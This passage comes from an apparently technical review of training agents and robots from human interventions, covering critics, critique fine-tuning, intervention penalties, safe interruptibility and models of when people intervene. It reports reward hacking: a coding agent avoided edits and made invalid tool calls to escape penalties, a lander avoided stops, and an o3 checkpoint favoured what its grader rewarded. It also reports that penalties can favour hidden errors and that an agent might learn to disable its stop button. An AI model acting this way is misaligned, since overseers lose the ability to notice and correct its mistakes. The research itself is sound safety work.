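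Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics. The *task critic*, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns only from the task reward. The *optimistic critic*, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, learns to predict

$$r + b\,I + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $I$ is 1 if a person was in control and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The value of the next state comes from the task critic, which knows nothing of the bonus, so the bonus counts only for the step that earned it. The policy then trains to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly.

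As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the data and the bonus has less influence. Q-OIL also includes some direct imitation of the person's actions, with a fixed weight of about 0.1, so it doesn't treat corrections purely as a hint.

Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. In two harder tests, they improved a pretrained vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. The comparison method combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which is what Q-OIL reduces to when $b = 0$.

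| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Training steps under human control, without the bonus | Training steps under human control, with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The evaluation had 30 trials for the backpack and only 10 for the beans, so the beans comparison is rough. A separate simulation confirmed that both critics were necessary. Success stayed steady with two critics for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but it fell as the bonus grew when there was only one critic.

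Whether to copy corrections or treat them as hints depends on the supervisor's skill. The researchers tested the methods with simulated supervisors of four skill levels. With a perfect supervisor, most methods did well, and HG-DAgger, which simply copies the corrections, was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, who completed the tasks themselves 42% to 58% of the time.

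### Training on explanations

A supervisor who corrects a language-model agent can also explain what was wrong. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested whether the explanation teaches anything that the corrected action does not. The supervisor was a model, Gemma 4 31B, which reviewed each turn of the learner's trajectories. For each mistake, it wrote a corrected action and a one-sentence critique, for example that the agent had clicked "Buy Now" before selecting the requested colour. The researchers call their method Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT) and compared four ways of training on the same mistakes:

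| Variant | What the learner has in its history | What it trains to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | Everything before the mistake | The corrected action |
| CAFT-Correction | The mistake too, and a message that flags it | The corrected action |
| CAFT-Critique | The same as CAFT-Correction | The critique |
| Full CAFT | The same as CAFT-Correction | The critique, then the corrected action |

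The three CAFT variants also train the learner on its own correct turns, with a tenth of the weight. During testing, the learner receives no flags and writes no critiques.

The four learners were Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and three Gemma 4 models, one of which was also the supervisor. They worked on airline and retail customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, and on purchases in WebShop, a simulated online store. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed.

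| Tasks | Learner | No training | Action distillation | CAFT-Correction | CAFT-Critique | Full CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Gemma E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Customer service | Gemma E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Customer service | Gemma 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Customer service | Nemotron 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
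| WebShop | Gemma E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| WebShop | Gemma E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop | Nemotron 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Much of this comes from Nemotron's gain of 27.3 points on WebShop, and the average over the other seven settings is 5.6. Critiques alone also beat corrected actions alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, even though the learner never trained on the right action for the turns it had got wrong. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, because the test sets had only 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping tasks. In the customer-service tests, the supervisor model also played the customer and judged part of the outcome, which may have favoured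 learners trained on its writing.

Zeng and colleagues leave open why critiques help so much. One plausible explanation is that a critique gives the reason for a correction, which applies wherever the same rule does, while the corrected action fits only one state. A critique also tends to imply the remedy, since an agent that learns it should have selected the colour before buying has little need to be told what to click.

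### When the supervisor knows more than the learner

A correction to an agent can rely on facts that the learner was never given, as did the edit that promised Priya the report on Thursday. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) studies this problem with a method called LEAP, in which GPT-4o corrected a much smaller model. One test used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. In a task that required putting two kettles in a cabinet, the supervisor had access to the game's hidden state, which showed a kettle on stove burner 4. It could tell the learner to go straight there, but in a new game the learner would have no way to work out a kettle's location before seeing it.

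Their analysis extends DAgger's guarantee to such a supervisor:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\epsilon + \gamma_N)$$

Here $J$ is expected return over $T$ steps, $\pi^E$ is the supervisor's policy, $H$ is the largest loss in return that one mistake can cause (the earlier $u$), and $\gamma_N$ is the training error left after $N$ rounds. The new term, $\epsilon$, is the smallest possible gap between the supervisor's actions and those of a policy without the hidden information. More hidden information improves the supervisor's performance but can also increase $\epsilon$.

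Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts that told the supervisor to make increasing use of information hidden from the learner. Before any corrections, the learner solved 65.7% of the test games. After one round of corrections, it solved 73.1% with a supervisor that used no hidden information, 91.0% with one at the middle level, and 5.2% with one that used the information freely. The best supervisor used the hidden information to choose the correction but gave a reason the learner could have thought of, such as that kettles are often on stoves or countertops.

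In theory, such a supervisor would choose action $a$ in proportion to

$$\pi^E(a \mid s)\; \pi^E(a \mid h)^{\lambda}$$

where $s$ includes the hidden facts, $h$ is the history that the learner can see, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the restriction. A correction gets a high probability only if the supervisor might also have given it without the hidden facts. Choudhury and Sodhi could not see GPT-4o's probabilities, so they approximated this rule with instructions in the prompt.

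Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, found that hidden information improved critiques. Their supervisor could see the reference solution, the scoring criteria and the customer's secret script. Removing this access lowered the three smaller learners' success on the customer-service tasks by 7.5 points on average.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. LEAP's learner also did much better when the supervisor used some hidden information than when it used none. The damage came from corrections that depended on facts the learner could not have. In WebShop, Zeng and colleagues told their supervisor to justify its critiques only with what the agent could see. Their customer-service prompt did not have this restriction, but there the agent has the company's written policy and the conversation in its history. If the agent skips a check that the policy requires, the reference solution helps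 the supervisor notice. Unlike the kettle's location, the reason for that correction is in the learner's own history.

The form of training may also matter. A CAFT learner writes critiques only after a flag, and it sees no flags once deployed. A leaked fact might therefore have less effect on its ordinary actions. Applying LEAP's five levels to critiques would test these explanations, but neither study did this.

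In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar et al., 2026) found that agents trained to match the better-informed copy imitated its confidence without its knowledge. One agent had to find the most frequent artist in a list of music recommendations. It looked up playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, the trained agent performed worse than the untrained model.

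*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. A learner without access to the hidden information can at best match the supervisor's behaviour averaged over the possible values of that information. If the kettle is on the stove in half the games and in a cabinet in the other half, the learner will go confidently to one or the other. The supervisor never needs to search, so the learner gets no examples of searching.

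Su and colleagues put the hidden information in the prompt instead. When the learner fails most of its attempts at a task, another model writes it a short instruction. The learner tries again and trains on the new attempts by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the instruction in its history throughout, so it never has to produce an action from information it can't see. This improved average scores by 7% to 58% over the same reinforcement learning without instructions.

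They also measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each action in the successful runs. In 78% of those runs, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total effect, and no run had more than three such turns. The learner could have chosen most of the other actions without the instruction, so even a well-informed trajectory may contain only a few steps that are unsafe to copy.

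Some leaks do no measurable harm. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the share of training traces that mentioned hidden information rose during training. A penalty reduced these mentions but made no difference to performance, and they did not become noticeably more common when the learner worked without the information. But the detector searched for words such as "secret" and "hint", so it would have missed a trace that simply stated a hidden fact, such as that the kettle is on the stove.

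## Treating an intervention as a penalty

Teegavarapu and colleagues give the learner a bonus for steps in which a person was in control. An older method penalises the learner for the step just before the person took over. The idea is that people can often tell that something is going wrong even if they can't fix it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A self-driving car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it would be better to avoid situations that require hard braking.

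### How the penalty spreads backwards

In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), the learner's last action before each intervention gets a reward of -1. Every other action, including the supervisor's, gets 0, and completing the task earns no reward. The supervisor's steps go into the training data as ordinary experience, but the learner doesn't train to imitate them.

In the coding example, the person took over at step 7, so step 6 gets the -1. Earlier steps share the blame through the discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

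| Step | What the agent did | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the test | -0.590 |
| 2 | Searched for the code | -0.656 |
| 3 | Edited the wrong file | -0.729 |
| 4 | Built on the wrong edit | -0.810 |
| 5 | Built on the wrong edit | -0.900 |
| 6 | Built on the wrong edit | -1 |
| 9–10 | Adapted a function and ran the test | 0 |

Based on this run alone, the sound first step gets almost as much blame as the wrong edit. More runs can separate the two. If the agent begins ten runs with the test and only this one leads to a takeover, the average return from step 1 is about -0.059, while the return from the wrong edit is still -0.729. HABC avoids the problem by giving no outcome label to any step before an intervention. RLIF labels all of these steps and relies on further experience to correct the errors. Correcting them is easier for a robot that repeats one task than for a coding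 agent, which rarely meets the same state twice.

### What Luo and colleagues proved and tested

The penalty is useful only if people tend to intervene when the learner does something bad. In the model that Luo and colleagues use, the supervisor judges actions with a reference value function. If the supervisor's own action would be better than the learner's by more than $\delta$, the supervisor intervenes with a probability $\beta$ greater than one half. Otherwise the probability is $1-\beta$. Let $V^*$ be the expected return of the best policy, $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy behind the supervisor's judgments, and $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the policy the supervisor follows after taking over. If the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ that maximises the intervention reward, then

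$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learner disagrees with the supervisor's two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum. Suppose that the best policy earns 100, and that the supervisor's judgment reflects a policy worth 95 but their clumsy driving earns only 60. The first term is then 5 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger.

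Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger by comparing upper bounds, but $\epsilon$ is defined slightly differently in the two bounds. For RLIF, it is the larger of the learner's disagreement rates with the supervisor's two policies, so the last term of its bound can be larger too. They also assume in the proof that neither of these policies would draw avoidable interventions.

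Their simulated experiments matched the theory. The supervisors were trained networks of varying skill, and a score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert. These are the results with the weakest supervisors:

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
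| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The learner far outperformed its supervisors, but a separate value function, which could be much better than their actions, determined when they intervened. RLIF did worse as that value function became less accurate. With the strongest supervisors, RLIF's lead was generally smaller, and a version of HG-DAgger did about as well on the walking task.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of interaction, or about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in 100% of tests. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

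Later results with people were less favourable. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated robots on two tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the interaction budget. HIL-SERL, which uses the task reward, also failed, so a longer budget might have changed the result. The researchers also found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, which doesn't fit RLIF's model of the supervisor.

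More recent systems use the penalty to supplement a task reward. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to make small adjustments to the actions of a fixed imitation policy. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure a reward of -2. The rewards for the last three actions before a person takes over are reduced by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, and only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized. The penalties therefore total at most about 0.2 per episode, too little to outweigh the task reward.

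On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% and had not converged after 30 minutes. Without direct imitation of the person's corrections, it reached only 20%. In this one ablation, the penalty, which reflects only that the person intervened, made learning faster, but imitating what the person did mattered much more.

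### When avoiding interventions is enough

An emergency stop gives the learner nothing to imitate. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, ask when stops alone are enough to recover the best policy. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor stops the agent after action $a$ in state $s$. The intervention rate of a policy is

$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\pi}[\phi(s,a)]$$

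where $d_\pi$ here records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted.

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Together the points fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The intervention rate is a linear function of the coordinates, so the policies with the lowest rate form a face of the polytope. This face may be a single corner or a large side containing many policies.

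If the best policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the supervisor stops every other action, the face is a single point, so a learner that avoids interventions finds the best policy. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action in one state, almost any policy that avoids that action is on the face. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the largest difference in true return between two policies on the face. If this difference is small, all the policies on the face earn nearly the same true return. If it is large, the learner's choice among them matters, but no general rule for choosing works for every objective, because whichever policy the rule picks, some objective would make another policy on the face better.

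In one example, a program supervised a simulated lunar lander and stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by staying away from the ground, which fully met its training objective.

The researchers' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), gets the missing information from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one trained on demonstrations. It maximises

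$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\omega$ is a small constant. The best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than $\pi_0$. If some policy avoids all interventions, then as $\omega$ approaches zero, RIFT selects a policy that avoids them while staying close to $\pi_0$. RLIF's algorithm instead favours randomness among the policies that avoid interventions, which helps explain why its results varied so much between runs.

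With the same stopping rule, RIFT learned to land. In a version of the lander task where the supervisor stopped any action with a value too far below the best one, RIFT succeeded in 99% of tests and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99% and RLIF in 1%. The advantage depends on what the prior policy has learned about the task. A prior trained only to avoid interventions succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve on it. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

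*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar problem with Composer, a commercial coding agent that the company Cursor trains on users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits fell until the developers changed the reward. The penalties did not come from interventions in the strict sense, but Composer had found a comparable way to avoid them without doing the task.

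### Fewer errors or fewer noticed errors

The lander at least fails in a way that anyone can see. A learner can also reduce interventions by making errors that the supervisor doesn't notice. If false alarms are rare, the proportion of runs with an intervention is roughly

$$P(\text{intervention}) \approx P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{error})$$

Suppose a coding agent makes a serious error in 20% of runs and the person notices 90% of those errors, and so intervenes in 18% of runs. If the agent halves its errors, the intervention rate falls to 9%. The rate also falls to 9% if the agent makes as many errors as before but the person notices only 45% of them, so the intervention penalty is the same in both cases.

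Missed errors do little harm to training if they are random. If the supervisor misses each error with probability $p$, the average penalty shrinks from -1 to $-(1-p)$, but bad actions still score worse than good ones. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with the lander, and RIFT succeeded in 95% of tests even when the supervisor failed to intervene 99% of the times it should have.

Penalising interventions is dangerous when some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose the person notices nine in ten wrong edits to the main program but only one in ten wrong edits to a configuration file. The average penalties are 0.9 and 0.1, even if both kinds of error do the same damage, so training discourages the visible errors much more strongly. If the agent can choose between a visible error and a hidden one, training favours the hidden one because its average penalty is lower, even if the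 agent has no intention to deceive.

Discounting adds to the effect, because the learner is penalized less for an error the longer it stays hidden. In the coding example, the wrong edit at step 3 has a return of -0.729. If the person had noticed the problem only after step 20, the same edit would have had a return of -0.167, although there would have been far more to undo.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) provides related evidence, though it concerns automatic scoring rather than interventions. It found that later checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 more often chose what they believed a grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

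A falling intervention rate alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the agent may be making fewer errors or the supervisor may be noticing fewer of them. Telling these apart requires a measure of errors that doesn't depend on the supervisor noticing them during the run. Luo and colleagues and Pronovost and colleagues tested for task success separately, but this is harder with real users. Jackson and colleagues report that after training on user responses, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both figures would also improve if users overlooked more mistakes.

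Even a separate test may miss errors if its definition of success is too loose. In one task that Iavorskaia and colleagues studied, a robot had to insert a lid into an opening one edge first to avoid damaging the parts. HIL-SERL did this in 84% of tests. It would have scored 100% if the researchers had also counted the lids it pushed straight through.

### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes the designer doesn't want the learner to learn anything from an interruption. A person may stop a robot because of the weather, which is no evidence that the robot chose badly. But interruptions can affect learning even without an explicit penalty. Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention reward to zero and treated each stop as the end of the task. Because a stop cut off all later reward, the lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They prevented this by having the learner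 estimate the value of the next state as though the run had continued.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this kind of bias. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes is the more important job. The paper also warns that an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

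Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. Jackson and colleagues saw a similar effect when they discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts received no negative reward.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which the person forces the agent to take certain actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its value function. Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move $Q(s,a)$ towards different targets:

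$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the new state, even if the agent doesn't take that action. If a person stops the robot outside, the Q-learning estimate for being outside still includes the reward for the box the robot could have carried. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action that actually followed, so the forced shutdown lowers its estimate.

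Orseau and Armstrong prove that this can change what Sarsa eventually learns. In their counterexample, with a discount factor of 0.5, the best policy has a value of 2 without interruptions, and an alternative that never leads to an interruption has a value of 1.8. If the person's interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of the best policy falls below 1.75, and Sarsa settles on the alternative. A modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this. When a person forces an action, it replaces $a_{\text{next}}$ in the update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

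The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa rest on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that can permanently delete a database doesn't meet this condition.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions therefore can't always take effect, although the probability that they do may approach 1 over time.
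- The reward function is correct. In RLIF, by contrast, interruptions are the only source of reward, so a learner that ignored them would have nothing to learn from.

The results also describe only the limit of endless learning. They don't bound how much interruptions can bias an agent before then.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safe in this way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the answer depends on the learning objective. The objectives of Q-learning and of a form of Sarsa that evaluates the agent's own choices instead of the forced ones ignore interruptions. An objective that directly maximises the total reward collected takes interruptions into account, because they change that total.

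REINFORCE and related methods such as GRPO, which researchers use to train language-model agents, also aim to increase the reward of whole runs. Interruptions probably affect this training too, unless the designer corrects for the effect. If takeovers tend to lower an agent's task reward, training may teach the agent to avoid whatever prompts them, even though nobody has set a penalty.

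## When people intervene and what their timing reveals

Several of the methods described so far depend on an assumption about when people step in. RLIF penalises the action just before a takeover, on the assumption that people react to bad actions. IWR gives takeovers extra weight because Mandlekar and colleagues observed that operators tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck. If people step in late, for other reasons, or only when they happen to be looking, a learner can draw the wrong conclusion from their timing.

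### Comparing the agent's action with one's own

In the usual model, people compare what the agent is about to do with what they would do themselves, and intervene if their own action is better by some threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add two complications. A person watching a robot has to decide before seeing its next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. Intervening also takes effort. If $a^h$ is the action the person would take in state $s$, the probability that they intervene is

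$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a^h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a^h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)}[Q(s,a)] - c\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, and $c = 1$. If the jar is glass and the person's own action would be better by 2.5, they intervene with probability 0.93. If the jar is plastic and their action would be better by only 0.5, the probability falls to 0.31.

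The learner doesn't know $Q$. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore assume that the person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so that a difference in value equals a difference in log-probability. With $\pi_h$ for the person's policy, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a^h \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}\big[\log \pi_h(a^h \mid s) - \log \pi_h(a \mid s)\big] - c\Big)\Big]$$

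MILE trains one network as $\pi_h$, which also becomes the robot's new policy, and another as $\hat\pi$. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the person intervened at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy imitates the person's corrections. The policy therefore also learns from steps where the person did not intervene. At those steps, the loss falls if the policy gives the action the person expected from the robot nearly as much probability as the person's own action.

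In one experiment, a robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole while a person supervised. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories each, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula, so those results don't show that people behave this way.

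A separate study tested the formula on 10 people, who intervened at about 30–40% of steps. MILE predicted their interventions better than a plain neural-network classifier or a rule that always predicted no intervention. But Korkmaz and Bıyık did not compare it with other theories of timing. They also acknowledge that it uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

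### Stepping in when progress stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues did compare theories of timing, using the 24 runs in which eight people supervised a simulated arm. They first checked whether the robot's actions were worse at the moments when people took over. Measured against a strong reference policy, the actions were about equally good at those moments and at others. What differed was the robot's recent progress:

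$$\text{progress over } k \text{ steps} = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

where $V^*$ is the reference policy's value function. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which this value had levelled off or fallen, and the pattern held for every participant and task.

A numerical example shows why a single action can reveal so little. Suppose the robot is 60 steps from the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, so its state has a value of about 0.55. An action that wastes one step is still worth 99% as much as the best action, a difference nobody would notice. But over 30 steps, a competent robot would raise the value to about 0.74, while one that hovers in place would stay at 0.55.

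The researchers turned this into a simple model of the supervisor. The person intervenes with one probability if progress over the last $k$ steps is below a threshold $\delta$, and with a lower probability otherwise. They chose a single $k$ and $\delta$ for all participants and tasks, and compared the model with RLIF's rule, which is based on how bad the current action is.

| Model of the supervisor | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions predicted |
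|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's overall rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. Two details may also have favoured it. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning data and the test data as held-out recordings, so the two may overlap. They also report that participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do this, the instruction would explain part of the result.

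In a second test, the researchers checked whether the model leads developers to the right conclusions. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success, then repeated the experiment with simulated supervisors that followed each of the three timing models. The stalled-progress model produced the same ranking as the human supervisors (a rank correlation of 1.0). The bad-action rule made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people, and random timing did the same for HIL-SERL. A developer who relied on either of these two could therefore choose the wrong algorithm.

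Two rankings of six algorithms would match perfectly by chance only 1 time in 720. But HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn within the time allowed when tested with people, so their relative order means little. The test also covered only two tasks.

If people react to a stall, a takeover is evidence about a stretch of behaviour rather than about the last action. RLIF's penalty of -1 falls on that last action, which may have been no worse than the twenty before it. The coding example fits this pattern, because the person stepped in only after the agent had made the wrong edit and then three more changes that got it no closer to a passing test.

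### Cues in the robot's movement

A robot can also move steadily towards the wrong place. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who each supervised a real robot arm for an hour. The arm had to insert blocks of four shapes into matching holes of the right colour, and participants could grab and push it at any time. The researchers planned its paths in advance and aimed some slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that each success would raise their pay, but the robot learned nothing and everyone received the full bonus. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

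The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would first intervene in each attempt. It used seven features of the movement, including how directly the arm was heading for the goal, how steady its direction was, how clearly the motion revealed its destination, and how much distance remained. A comparison network used only the efficiency of the path, following the common assumption that people correct a robot more often as its behaviour gets further from optimal. The seven-feature network predicted interventions better across 200 random splits of the data.

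Removing any single feature made only a modest difference, so people probably responded to several cues. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions, except when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. This can be consistent with the finding about stalled progress, because distance at one moment is different from progress over a period, and an arm that follows a smooth planned path has little opportunity to stall. The cues that matter probably depend on how the robot fails.

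Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the movement as well as its current state. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because both networks received the movement as a sequence and differed only in the number of features. The recordings of the simulated arm are more direct evidence, since they compare the current action with recent progress.

### What silence can mean

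People let most of an agent's actions pass without comment. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), treat this silence as information. They assume a person supervising a robot regards some set of states and actions as "good enough" and doesn't interfere while the robot stays inside it, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves the set, the person takes over and brings it back.

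Their algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning, learns a cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action, with lower values for better actions. It divides every run into three parts:

1. The robot's steps up to shortly before the takeover are good enough. Their cost should be at most a threshold $B$, and the loss is $\max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - B)$.
2. The last stretch before the takeover is bad. Its cost should be above $B$, and the loss is $\max(0,\, B - Q_\theta(s,a))$. The designer chooses what fraction of the robot's steps to count as bad, and can include the first moments of the takeover as well.
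3. During the takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

HG-DAgger uses only the third part, so a car trained with it learns to get back from the edge of the track but not to prefer the middle. With all three parts, a car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human driving, about a minute's worth. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that Spencer and colleagues' method consistently beat HG-DAgger in simulation but needed slightly more human data on a real robot.

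The method depends on where the designer draws the line between good enough and bad. In the coding example, the agent acted for six steps before the takeover. If the designer labels the last third as bad, only steps 5 and 6 count as bad, and the wrong edit at step 3 counts as good enough. The labels are right only if the designer marks the last two thirds as bad, and the next run might need a different fraction.

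It also depends on the person noticing. Let $p$ be the proportion of steps that are bad, $d$ the probability that the person intervenes at a bad step, and $f$ the probability that they intervene at a good one. The chance that a step was bad although the person stayed silent is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose one step in ten is bad and the person interrupts 2% of good steps. If they catch 90% of bad steps, the chance that a step they don't interrupt is bad falls from 10% to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, the chance falls to about 7%. If they have left the room, it stays at 10%, but the algorithm would still record every step as good enough. Another reviewer raised this problem, noting that people can't pay constant attention and that a lapse of a second or two can matter in driving.

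Delay weakens the evidence even when people are watching. In the study with coloured holes, only 6.5% of the corrections came in the first 70% of the planned movement, although the researchers had aimed some of the paths at the wrong hole from the start. Participants may not have been able to tell where the arm was going, or may have found it easier to let it come close and then move it the last few centimetres. In either case, their silence during most of the movement did not mean they approved of it. MILE's effort term $c$ allows for the second possibility, so under that model silence shows only that a correction didn't seem worth the effort.

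Trust also affects when people intervene. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Wang, Fitzgerald and others found that people tended to intervene earlier, not later, when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes did so unnecessarily. One person may therefore correct a movement that another would let pass, depending on what each has seen the robot do before.

People's standards can also change. A reviewer suggested that behaviour good enough for a beginner may no longer be acceptable once the robot has improved, so people's earlier silence can become misleading. Spencer and colleagues left trust and differences between supervisors to future work. Until a system can measure these things, it is safer to give silence much less weight than an explicit correction, and none when there is no sign that the person was watching.

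### Inferring the goal from the timing

Timing may be more useful in combination with the correction itself. When a person grabs the arm, the robot would benefit from knowing at once where the block should go, without waiting for the person to finish. Wang and colleagues tested whether the moment of the intervention helps. They considered every point on a grid of 40 by 60 cm as a possible goal and scored it by

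$$P(g \mid t_c, c, \xi) \;\propto\; P(t_c \mid g, \xi)^{\alpha}\; P(c \mid g)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $g$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the robot's planned path, $t_c$ is the time of the intervention, and $c$ is the place where the person grabs the gripper together with the direction of their first push. The first factor comes from the network that predicts interventions. It measures how likely a person who wanted goal $g$ would be to step in at that moment. If someone stops an arm that is moving straight towards the red hole, for example, red becomes less likely. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.8, which worked best in trial runs.

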